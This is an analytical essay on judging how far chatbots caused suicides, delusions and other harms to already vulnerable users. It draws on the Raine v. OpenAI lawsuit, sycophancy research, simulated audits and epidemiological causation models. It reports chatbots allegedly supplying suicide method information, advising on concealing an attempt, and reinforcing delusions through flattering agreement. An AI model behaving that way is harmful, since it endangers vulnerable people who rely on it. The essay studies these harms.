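# Judging how far a chatbot caused a harm when the user was already vulnerable

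## The dispute over what chatbots cause

Hundreds of millions of people use a chatbot every week, and some of them are already vulnerable, meaning that a condition or circumstance, such as bipolar disorder or suicidal thoughts, raises their risk of harm. When a vulnerable user dies, attempts suicide or develops a delusion, people disagree about how much the chatbot contributed, because the vulnerability came first and web forums, videos or search engines might have had the same effect. Lawyers in the United States are arguing this question in dozens of lawsuits, the best known of which is *Raine v. OpenAI*.

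### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. Their *Complaint* accuses the company of defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other things. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the parents' account, Adam first used ChatGPT for homework, later talked to it about his mental health, and in December told it that he was thinking of suicide. They allege that the chatbot then gave him information about methods, only sometimes offered crisis resources, and advised him on hiding the signs of a March attempt. They also allege that it offered to help with a suicide note and told him that he did not owe his family his survival. Their lawyers counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam,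 1,275 by ChatGPT, and 377 messages that OpenAI's systems had classed as self-harm content.

In OpenAI's answer of 25 November 2025, its lawyers called the death a tragedy but wrote that it "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to a Bloomberg report republished by Carrier Management (2025), they said Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts and other risk factors for several years before he first used it. They also wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They added that in his last weeks he told the chatbot he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and that they had ignored him.

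In a passage quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI's lawyers also attributed the harm, "directly and proximately, in whole or in part", to Adam's own misuse or unforeseeable use of the product. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* lists the violations they alleged: he used ChatGPT without a parent's permission, used it for self-harm, and got round its safety measures. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting a boy for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

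OpenAI complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had quoted the chats selectively. It had given the court the transcripts under seal, and by mid-December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The first public accounts of the conversations therefore came from excerpts that one side or the other had picked. The 1,275 mentions and the 100 referrals may overlap, because a reply that urges someone to call a crisis line will often mention suicide. Neither figure shows how Adam's life would have gone without the replies.

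### Prior illness and ready alternatives

When OpenAI points to his earlier suicidal thoughts, it is arguing from vulnerability, meaning that he was already ill. People often confuse this with an argument from substitution, that he could have found the same thing elsewhere. Substitution means that a user turns to forums, videos, search or another chatbot when the first chatbot is absent or refuses. The two arguments depend on different facts. Medical records and old messages can help show whether a person was ill, but they reveal very little about what that person would have found on a forum on a given night.

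The argument from vulnerability does not by itself show that the chatbot made no difference. Most people who have suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide, so other things can affect whether and when a death happens, and a chatbot may be one of them. In such cases, called amplification, the chatbot makes a harm the user was already at risk of more likely, earlier or worse. The argument does provide a rival explanation for the harm. If a person with no psychiatric history becomes delusional after weeks of long conversations, the sequence of events is some evidence that the chatbot contributed. It is weaker evidence if the person had had similar episodes before.

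Some plaintiffs make their illness central to their case. In July 2026, a Californian man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI, alleging that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Pointing out that he was already ill would not rebut his claim, because his illness is part of it.

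The argument from substitution succeeds only if whatever the user would have turned to instead would have done roughly what the chatbot did, so its strength depends on which part of the chatbot's conduct is in dispute. In the Raine case, it is strongest for the alleged information about methods, because a fact is much the same wherever a person reads it. It is weaker for the alleged remark about what Adam owed his family, because that remark responded to something he had just written.

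A later case has the opposite pattern. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents his family, describes him as healthy, with no history of mental health problems, and alleges that ChatGPT led him through philosophical conversations into believing that life was suffering and death was freedom. If that is right, little supports the argument from vulnerability apart from his age. OpenAI could still argue substitution, since any library holds what the Stoics wrote about death. The family could reply that the chatbot raised these ideas unprompted, so he would have had no reason to look for them elsewhere.

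### Exposure, baseline and marginal contribution

Each of these arguments compares what happened with something that did not happen, and nobody can assess that comparison until it is stated. The exposure is the thing whose effect is in question, either use of the chatbot or use of a particular faulty feature. In the Raine case, the exposure could be all of Adam's use of ChatGPT from his first homework question onwards, or only the chatbot's continued discussion of suicide after OpenAI's systems had classed his messages as self-harm content.

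Whether ChatGPT's 100 referrals count in OpenAI's favour depends on how the exposure is defined. If the exposure is all of Adam's use, they do, because he would not have received them without ChatGPT. If it is only the faulty feature, they don't affect the comparison, because a repaired ChatGPT would presumably have made them too.

The baseline is what would have happened without the exposure. For the whole of Adam's use, it is his life without ChatGPT, including whatever he would have turned to instead. The marginal contribution is the difference in harm between what happened and the chosen baseline. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 vulnerable people use a chatbot for a year and 15 of them attempt suicide. Suppose also that 10 would have done so with no chatbot and nothing in its place, and 13 if they had gone to forums instead. The chatbot's marginal contribution is then 5 attempts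 compared with the first baseline and 2 compared with the second. In both cases, the illness accounts for most of the attempts and the chatbot adds some.

Lawyers and epidemiologists also separate general from specific causation. General causation is about whether an exposure can cause a kind of harm at all. For example, plaintiffs' lawyers asserted in a November 2025 petition that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users" (attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). Specific causation is about whether the exposure caused a particular person's harm. The same lawyers allege that Zane Shamblin, who was 23, died as a result of using ChatGPT.

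Proving specific causation requires proof of general causation, but that proof is not enough. In the invented group, the chatbot can cause suicide attempts, since it raises their number from 10 to 15, but nobody could identify the 5 people who would not otherwise have attempted suicide. In its statement about Adam's death, OpenAI denied specific causation. The company could win on that point even if chatbots do sometimes cause suicides, and it could still lose another case.

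### Whether, how much, and who answers for it

Disputes over what a chatbot caused often raise three questions together: whether the chatbot made a difference to what happened, how large the difference was, and whether the developer should be held responsible for it. Evidence that settles one question may be useless for another, and the main approaches to causation were designed for different questions.

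The counterfactual approach to deciding whether a chatbot made a difference is to imagine the same person in the same circumstances without the chatbot, and ask whether the harm would still have happened. Courts use a version called the but-for test, under which conduct is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. The test suits single cases and gives a yes-or-no answer. It is awkward to apply to suicide, because a person's intentions can shift within hours and there is no record of what would have happened without the chatbot.

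Epidemiologists estimate the size of the difference by comparing how often a harm occurs among people with the exposure and among similar people without it. This gives them a rate for a group, which cannot settle what happened to an individual such as Adam Raine. Their results also bear on general causation, meaning whether the exposure makes any difference at all. Such comparisons are needed because ChatGPT has so many users. The petition cites OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million a week in August 2025. Among that many people, some would die by suicide shortly after talking to ChatGPT even if the conversations had no effect, so a list of cases, however long, cannot establish a rate.

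Proximate cause is a legal doctrine under which defendants are responsible for only some of the harms they cause. Courts therefore apply it only after they have found, or assumed, that the defendant's conduct was a cause. If a man asks a chatbot for bus times, catches the bus it recommends and dies when the bus crashes, he would have lived without the chatbot's answer, but hardly anyone would hold the developer liable. Conversely, a developer who carelessly releases a product that gives a dangerous reply may be open to criticism even if the reply had no effect because the user closed the window without reading it.

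OpenAI's answer in the Raine case makes arguments about both causation and responsibility. The earlier suicidal thoughts bear on whether ChatGPT made a difference and how much. The referrals can serve as evidence that its net effect was small or even protective, and also that the company took care, which concerns responsibility. The misuse argument concerns only responsibility. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's flat denial that ChatGPT caused the death, because misuse of ChatGPT can have caused the death only if ChatGPT played some part in it. The lawyers seem to have recognised this, since Gizmodo quotes them on the "extent that any 'cause' can be attributed" to the death, which is the usual way of pleading a second defence in case the first one fails. Edelson's retort about how the product was programmed also concerns responsibility, and leaves open what would have happened to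 Adam without it.

### The lawsuits and their status in December 2026

In November 2025, seven more suits followed the Raines'. They concerned six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide, Fortune (2025) reported. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge joined twelve cases in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431), under a Californian procedure that brings related suits from different counties before one judge. By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Suicide and delusion are the harms most often alleged in the twelve original cases. Other plaintiffs have sued over violence,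 including victims of a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. They allege that executives overrode a safety team that wanted to refer the attacker's account to the authorities, which OpenAI denies, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Other suits concern medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. A Florida pastor alleges that the chatbot led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Nine states have also sued, eight of them on a single day in October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

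These numbers measure the amount of litigation and can't show how often chatbots do harm, because many injured people never sue and some who do will turn out to be wrong about the cause.

The coordinated cases are still at an early stage. OpenAI supported the request to join them, while the Raines opposed it. The February order put the cases on hold until a coordinating judge, now Ethan Schulman, took over. A central dispute before him is whether ChatGPT is a product, as the families argue, or a service, as OpenAI argues. If it is a service, the stricter rules of product liability do not apply, but the families would have to prove causation under either product liability or negligence. There appears to have been no ruling on causation in the proceeding by the start of December 2026. A federal ruling in April did not decide causation either. Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt a suit over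 a man who killed his mother and then himself, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that he was deciding only whether the case overlapped too much with those in the state courts.

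## How a chatbot can act on an existing vulnerability

A court needs some account of how a chatbot could make someone's illness worse before it can find that one did. The account psychiatrists have discussed most is a feedback loop, in which a user's messages and the chatbot's replies make each other steadily more extreme.

### The feedback loop

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in detail. "Folie à deux" is a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other.

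The loop begins when a user writes something distorted, for example that his colleagues are plotting against him. The chatbot tends to agree. This tendency, called sycophancy, probably arises because companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of sample replies. People give higher ratings to replies that match their beliefs, so the training rewards agreement.

The reply then strengthens the user's belief. People give extra weight to evidence that fits what they already think, and a fluent, confident reply can seem like a second opinion even when it only restates the user's own. Many people with psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) also form firm beliefs on little evidence, so one agreeable reply may persuade them more than it would other people.

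As a result, the user sounds more certain in the next message. The model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, which now contains both the belief and the model's agreement with it. A reply that fits this history will often affirm the belief again, and the loop repeats.

The same steps could apply to despair, except that the model would match the user's mood instead of endorsing a claim. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) reviews experiments in which models adapted their style and wording to the other speaker's. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced people's moods. However, most research on the loop concerns delusions, and there is less evidence for the account of suicidal despair.

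Some steps have better evidence than others. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed the conversations of 19 users and found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. Researchers know much less about whether agreement changes what an ill person believes. Augustin and colleagues point to preliminary evidence that sycophantic replies make people more certain of their views. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and do not know how common the loop is among vulnerable people or anyone else.

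### Memory, long sessions and isolation

Many chatbots keep a profile of each user that carries over between conversations, which could strengthen the loop. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students in the United States use a chatbot for two weeks. They then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without each student's history, and measured how often the replies took the writer's side. A memory profile raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference in GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after an artificial conversation that had nothing to do with the user, so any long conversation may make some models more agreeable.

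*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how the length of the conversation history affects a chatbot's replies. The researchers took transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm, and had each model reply to a user message given the conversation up to that point. When they added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Part of such effects could come from models imitating delusional replies already in the history. But after the researchers adjusted for this, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points.

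The rate of delusional replies also depended heavily on the model. Given the same histories, it was 50.3% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for the newer GPT-5.4, so evidence about one version of a chatbot may be of little use in judging the next. The researchers never fed the new replies back into the conversation, so they tested only how the history affects the reply, not how the user reacts to it.

OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations, as Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) note in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*. In OpenAI's own 40-turn test on suicide and self-harm, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version stayed more stable. If someone came to harm while using the August version, the October version would be a baseline for comparison, because it is much the same product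 with that fault reduced.

A chatbot can also do harm when every reply looks safe, for example through the compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people that Morrin and colleagues list. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also mentions sleep disturbance and social withdrawal as risk factors for psychosis that chatbot use may increase. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it cannot reject them. They may then see less of their friends and relatives, who are the people most likely to question a delusion.

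How a chatbot causes harm affects which exposure to assess. Suppose someone becomes manic, meaning extremely energetic and overconfident, after weeks of talking to a chatbot through the night. If the lost sleep did the damage, a chatbot that politely contradicted every delusion might have done nearly as much harm. The exposure to assess would then be chatbot use itself, because comparing the chatbot with a less sycophantic one would miss most of the effect.

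### Simulated conversations

Researchers cannot ethically try to make ill people worse, so they have simulated such people instead. Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a worker with some degree of paranoia and a second copy play the chatbot. Each conversation began with the worker wondering whether his team had left him out of lunch on purpose, and ran for ten turns. The chatbot had one of six personas, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

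Dohnány and colleagues found that, across 300 conversations, a more paranoid message from either the user or the chatbot predicted a more paranoid reply from the other, even after adjusting for how paranoid each had already been. The coefficients were 0.45 from user to chatbot and 0.37 from chatbot to user, where zero would mean no influence.

This shows that the loop can occur, but not how often. Some of the chatbots were instructed to reinforce paranoia. The same model also played both roles, so the "user" who grew more paranoid was a language model fitting its output to the conversation. The simulation therefore cannot test the most uncertain step, which is whether a chatbot's reply changes what a person believes.

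*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger audit, SIM-VAIL, of nine chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. Each user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. The researchers ran each of the 30 resulting profiles three times with each chatbot, producing 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Two Claude models scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions related to mental health.

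Scores for concerning behaviour rose as the conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. Those users also got the worst replies overall, followed by users with depression or insecure attachment, then users with OCD. The user's aim also affected the replies. Users with OCD generally got fairly safe replies unless they wanted to depend on the chatbot or sought help with something risky. Scores were lower when the researchers simulated healthy users with the same six aims.

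Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute this pattern to how a reply interacts with the user's particular problem. Warmth that would comfort most people may deepen the dependence of someone who fears abandonment, and agreement may reinforce the beliefs of someone with psychosis. If so, a developer needs some idea of who is reading a reply to judge whether it is safe.

Scores varied widely across the nine chatbots, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest and Grok 4 highest. Newer versions generally did better than older ones, except among the Grok models. Claude models had played the users and done the scoring, so the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average score rose from 1.02 to 1.9, still below the 3.02 that the original Claude judge had given the next-best chatbot.

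They also had 27 clinicians rate a sample of the replies. The clinicians' ratings correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41, so the judge was about as reliable as a single clinician on a question where clinicians often disagree.

Part of the rise over turns comes from the study's design. Claude had instructions to provoke a failure and ended a conversation once it judged that it had succeeded, so the scores partly measure how well each chatbot withstood pressure that many real users would never apply.

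In one of the audit's experiments, the researchers took the first reply in a conversation that scored 7 or more, replaced it with a calmer version, and continued the conversation from both the original and the replacement. The chatbot's later replies scored about 0.4 points lower after the calmer reply, and the difference lasted for the five turns they tested. A bad reply therefore makes later ones slightly worse, which supports the claim that conversation history affects later replies.

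None of this measures harm to a person, because a simulated user has no illness that could get worse. It cannot lose sleep, stop taking medication or attempt suicide, and it never gets bored or phones a friend. The simulations also last only ten turns, while some real conversations last for weeks. Even real transcripts have limits, because two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and Morrin and colleagues note that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They recommend asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider contrary evidence and how strongly they want to continue, and then tracking how they sleep and behave. Without such measurements, simulations only partly support general causation, by showing that chatbots produce the kind of replies the loop requires.

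### Vulnerability and chatbot as joint causes

The loop, if it works as described, needs a vulnerable user. Epidemiologists have a model in which both the loop and the user's illness can be causes. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a cause of a case of disease as something that came before it and without which, with other conditions fixed, the case would not have occurred or would have occurred later. A case occurs when a full set of these causes is present, and removing any one of them would prevent or delay that case.

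They give the example of a person whose old head injury has left them with poor balance. Years later, the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice both caused the fracture, although they acted years apart. The lack of a handrail may also have been a cause.

People often blame whichever cause varies among the cases they can compare. Rothman and Greenland describe a kind of fowl that develops yellow legs only if it has certain genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees yellow legs in only one, and blames the genes. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain but uses both yellow and white corn, blames the feed. OpenAI and the families suing it may disagree for a similar reason. The company sees hundreds of millions of people using its product, most of them without a crisis, so the illness stands out. A family sees one person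 who had lived with an illness for years and came to harm after starting to use a chatbot, so they notice the chatbot.

In an invented example, 1,000 people who are vulnerable to psychosis use a chatbot heavily, and 12 of them have a psychotic episode within a year. None of the 12 would have had one with the vulnerability alone or with the chatbot alone. All 12 would have stayed well without the chatbot, so the chatbot accounts for 100% of the cases. The vulnerability also accounts for 100%, for the same reason. The shares add up to 200% because every case counts once under each cause.

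Real shares would usually be lower, since vulnerable people also fall ill without chatbots. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with made-up rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, there are 12 cases a year per 100,000. If they only drank, there would be 3, and if they only smoked, there would be 4. Smoking therefore accounts for 9 of the 12 cases (75%) and drinking for 8 (67%).

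So nobody can work out a chatbot's share by subtracting the illness's share from 100%. Some scientists made this mistake when they disputed a 1970s estimate that up to 40% of cancer was attributable to work. They argued that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes left too little of the total for work.

The model shows that a vulnerability and a chatbot can both be necessary, but not that they were in any particular case, because a heavy user may also fall ill through a set of components that does not include the chatbot. The model also does not rule out that another source, such as a web forum, could have supplied the same missing component.

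### Triggering, hastening, worsening and accompanying an illness

Under Rothman and Greenland's definition, something is a cause even if it only makes a disease start earlier. It is therefore useful to separate four things a chatbot might have done, based on how the illness would have gone without the chatbot.

| The chatbot... | Without the chatbot | Evidence that would point to this |
|---|---|---|
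| triggered an episode | No episode | No symptoms before heavy use, and no later episodes without it |
| hastened an episode | The same episode, but later | Later episodes without heavy use; in large groups, heavy users fall ill earlier than similar people |
| worsened an episode | A milder or shorter episode | Symptoms first, then a clear decline as use increases, and improvement when only the use stops |
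| accompanied an episode | Much the same episode | Symptoms first, then heavy use, with a course like that of earlier episodes |

A chatbot can easily become part of an illness without changing it. People have long had delusions about the technology of their day. In 1810 a doctor described a patient, James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a machine called an "air loom" was influencing him. The machine did not exist, so it cannot have made him ill. Likewise, a patient's belief that a chatbot is a god does not show that the chatbot caused the delusion.

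Heavy chatbot use can also be a symptom of the user's condition. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that a psychiatric vulnerability leads to intensive chatbot use, which then makes the condition worse. Mania, for instance, reduces the need for sleep, so a burst of messages at 3 a.m. may be its first sign. Because chat logs are dated, they can show whether a strange idea appeared first in the user's messages or the chatbot's, although the user may have had it long before typing it.

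Doctors often investigate a suspected cause by removing it, then seeing whether the symptoms return when it is reintroduced. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports a case that resembles such a test. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe, during long chatbot sessions, that she could communicate with her dead brother. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication and relapsed three months later while using chatbots intensively. But she had also stopped the antipsychotic and restarted prescription stimulants, so the chatbot's effect can't be separated from the effects of those changes.

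Triggering and hastening are especially hard to tell apart because in both cases a person who was well falls ill after using a chatbot. Whether the illness returns without chatbot use can be seen only over the following years, and even if it does, the first episode may have made later ones more likely.

### The case of a 13-year-old girl

Many components can be present in a single case. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a London case in which parents took their 13-year-old daughter to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, confusion, bizarre behaviour and no sleep. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot on her phone, beginning three months earlier. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives and ancestral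 practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later recalled staying up for five hours at night to talk to it, and called it "a replacement friend".

Many other factors could explain her illness. She probably had a viral infection and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. She had been anxious and depressed in the past, sometimes with suicidal thoughts, and mood disorders ran in her family. She was also lonely, under pressure at school and upset by romantic rejections. Extensive tests found no underlying physical disease. Her manic symptoms disappeared over three weeks of intensive treatment, which included an antipsychotic. About two months after she fell ill, she had a depressive episode, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

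Her diagnosis and family history make it unlikely that the chatbot caused her illness without an existing vulnerability. It could have hastened the illness, since bipolar disorder might have appeared later anyway, or worsened it. The ancestral voices she heard matched the subject of her chats, which suggests that the conversations shaped what she experienced, but she had raised that subject herself. The chatbot, the caffeine, the mania or all three together could have caused her sleeplessness. Aquilina concludes that chatbots may trigger or prolong serious mental illness in combination with other risk factors. This fits the component-cause model but does not establish what this chatbot did.

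### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

The popular name for such cases is "AI psychosis", though some writers prefer "AI-induced psychosis". Nielsen and Osler object to both terms in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026), and consider the first too broad. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), for example, applies "AI psychosis" to the onset or worsening of any "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use of AI. That definition would include an anxious person who worries more and sleeps badly but remains in full contact with reality.

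Nielsen and Osler object to "induced" because it claims too much. So many people use chatbots that, if these could cause psychosis in healthy people, clinics should be seeing far more of it. Some clinical experience supports this argument. According to Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the Boston psychiatrist John Torous expected a wave of patients after reading the news reports, but it never came. Nielsen and Osler think chatbots are more likely to "kindle or aggravate" existing problems, and add that people with those problems may seek out the most intense conversations. They compare the term with "job loss psychosis", which would caricature how mental illness arises. They note that even drug-induced psychosis seems to require some predisposition.

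The argument from numbers is strong against a common effect but weaker against a rare one, which could go unnoticed among the psychotic episodes that occur every year anyway. It is also not evidence against amplification, which can happen without a chatbot making any healthy person ill. In the invented example above, the chatbot accounted for all 12 cases, although nobody without the vulnerability had an episode. Losing a job can likewise help cause a breakdown in a vulnerable person, even though "job loss psychosis" would be a poor name for it.

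The difference matters for the lawsuits. The Californian man who says ChatGPT fed his bipolar delusions does not need to show that it can make healthy people psychotic. The plaintiffs' lawyers who wrote that chatbots can cause psychosis in "unsuspecting users" are more open to the objection, at least if they meant users with no vulnerability.

A claim that a chatbot amplified an illness still needs evidence. Augustin and colleagues take the idea of amplification seriously, but they write that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion to develop. They consider it an open question whether AI triggered or amplified the illnesses in these cases or merely became part of them.

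Nielsen and Osler also criticise the comparison with *folie à deux*. In the classic condition, a person with psychosis passes a delusion to someone without psychosis, whereas a chatbot has no psychosis. Augustin and colleagues agree that the term is only a metaphor. The feedback loop does not depend on the comparison, because a chatbot's reply can strengthen a user's belief whether or not the chatbot shares it.

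In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) use the term "AI-associated psychosis" because it describes the connection without asserting a cause. A doctor can record that a psychosis was associated with AI without first deciding what the chatbot did. Au Yeung and colleagues see some advantages in recognising it as a distinct condition, because clinicians would be more likely to ask patients about chatbots and researchers could count cases by the same criteria. But they also warn against defining a syndrome from anecdotes when existing diagnoses may already allow for AI use as a contributing factor.

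## What the user would have done without the chatbot

Even if a chatbot can make an illness worse, how much it did so in a particular case depends on what the user would have done without it. A teenager without ChatGPT might have gone to sleep, talked to a friend or spent the night on a website that encourages self-harm. The chatbot's estimated effect depends on which of these it is compared with, so two people who agree on everything that happened can still disagree about how much harm it caused.

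### Four baselines

One baseline is the user's life with no chatbot. Parents deciding whether to let a child open an account need this comparison, and so do governments considering a ban. The baseline is incomplete unless it specifies what the user would have done instead, because some people would have looked elsewhere for what the chatbot gave them and others would not.

Another comparison is with the same chatbot without the faulty feature. The user keeps the homework help and the crisis referrals, and loses only, say, the chatbot's tendency to agree with whatever he writes. An engineer needs this comparison to decide whether a fix is worth making.

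The user might also have opened a rival chatbot, which takes seconds. The effect would depend on which rival they chose and how they reached it. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, put 30 questions about suicide to models from five companies. They asked each question 100 times through the company's own app and 100 times through the interface that outside developers use to build products. Clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. For the riskiest questions, the apps gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time and the developer interfaces 24.8%. For questions one level lower, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%.

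If one company's app refused to answer a user's question, and the question was among the riskiest, a rival's app would usually have refused too. A small app built on the same models without added safeguards might have been more likely to answer. On questions one risk level lower, a rival's app would have answered about half the time.

The remaining baseline is the older internet of forums, videos and search engines, which people usually mean when they say a user would have found the same thing anyway. But Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* that search results may now include an AI-written overview, so a person who searches instead of chatting may still read a language model's answer.

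### Why a court removes only the wrongful conduct

In a negligence case, a court asks what would have happened if the defendant had acted carefully and everything else had stayed the same. If a speeding driver hits a pedestrian, the court imagines the same driver on the same road at a safe speed. It does not imagine that the driver stayed at home, although the pedestrian would have been safe then too. Driving is lawful, and the driver is liable only for harm that results from driving badly. If the court imagined no journey at all, it would also hold the driver responsible for accidents that no careful driver could have avoided.

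The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Offering one to the public is lawful, so the families have to identify something wrong with how OpenAI designed ChatGPT or what the company told users. A defective design claim naturally compares what happened with what would have happened if ChatGPT had been designed more safely. For a failure-to-warn claim, the comparison is with the same chatbot carrying a proper warning, and the dispute becomes whether the user or his parents would have acted on it.

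What GPT-4o should be compared with depends on what the plaintiffs say OpenAI did wrong. The families who sued in November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early. If that was the wrong, GPT-4o should be compared with whatever their relatives would have used if OpenAI had waited, probably an older version of ChatGPT. A jury would then need evidence about how that older version handled similar conversations.

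### An invented cohort

We can also compare the chatbot with a safer version of itself. Suppose that 100,000 vulnerable people use a chatbot for a year and 150 of them seriously harm themselves. Suppose also that 120 would have done so if they had all used forums, videos or search instead, and 100 if they had been given a safer version of the chatbot. The figure of 100 includes people who would have left the safer version for something else because it wouldn't talk to them the way they wanted. Excluding them would make the safer version look more effective than it is.

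| Situation (all figures invented) | Serious self-harm cases in a year | Chatbot's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot as it was | 150 | |
| Forums, videos or search instead | 120 | 30 |
| A safer version of the chatbot | 100 | 50 |

In this example, repairing the chatbot prevents more cases than removing it because the repaired chatbot is better for these people than the forums and videos they would otherwise use. If those sources had been harmless, removing the chatbot might have prevented more.

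A developer defending itself would prefer a baseline of 120, because its contribution then falls to 30. In a claim about faulty design, the right baseline is 100, because the developer could have sold the safer version. A government considering a ban on the chatbot would need to use 120, because a ban would send people to the alternatives.

Both contributions are net figures. A chatbot may lead some people to harm themselves and stop others from doing so, so 30 extra cases could mean that it harmed 30 people and protected nobody, or that it harmed 80 and protected 50. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) gives a real example from San Francisco. According to one study, self-driving taxis there had far fewer accidents than taxis with human drivers. One of them then dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, a mistake a human driver would not have made. The taxis could have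 reduced injuries overall and still caused that one.

Lehner and Yeo also argue that people notice AI's harms more than its benefits. In their illustration, which uses assumed numbers, a hospital learns of 80% of the cases in which AI caused a doctor to miss a cancer, but only 1% of the cases in which AI led a doctor to find one. The same is probably true of chatbots. After a death, relatives and lawyers read the transcripts, but few people investigate why someone felt better the next morning.

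### The parts of a substitution argument

Nobody has real figures like the 120, and in a single case the argument from substitution has to rest on evidence about one person. It combines four claims, which an investigator can test separately:

- The user would have looked for a substitute.
- The substitute would have contained the same content.
- It would have given the same encouragement.
- The user would have acted at the same time.

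Old searches and forum accounts can help show whether the user would have looked for the information elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues note that young people seeking information about mental health usually start with a search engine, so a user who already had a question could plausibly have searched for an answer. This is less plausible if the chatbot introduced the subject, as Mathias Habib's family alleges. An investigator can check what the user would have found by repeating the searches they would probably have made. Encouragement and timing are harder to reconstruct because they depend on how other people would have replied and how the user would have felt.

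The argument weakens quickly when it needs all four claims. If each had, say, an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all were true would be only 41%. Some cases need fewer claims. If the family complains only about a piece of information, the developer doesn't need to show that a forum would have been equally encouraging.

Even if the argument fails, the developer can still argue that the illness alone would have led to the attempt.

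### Whether people switch when one option closes

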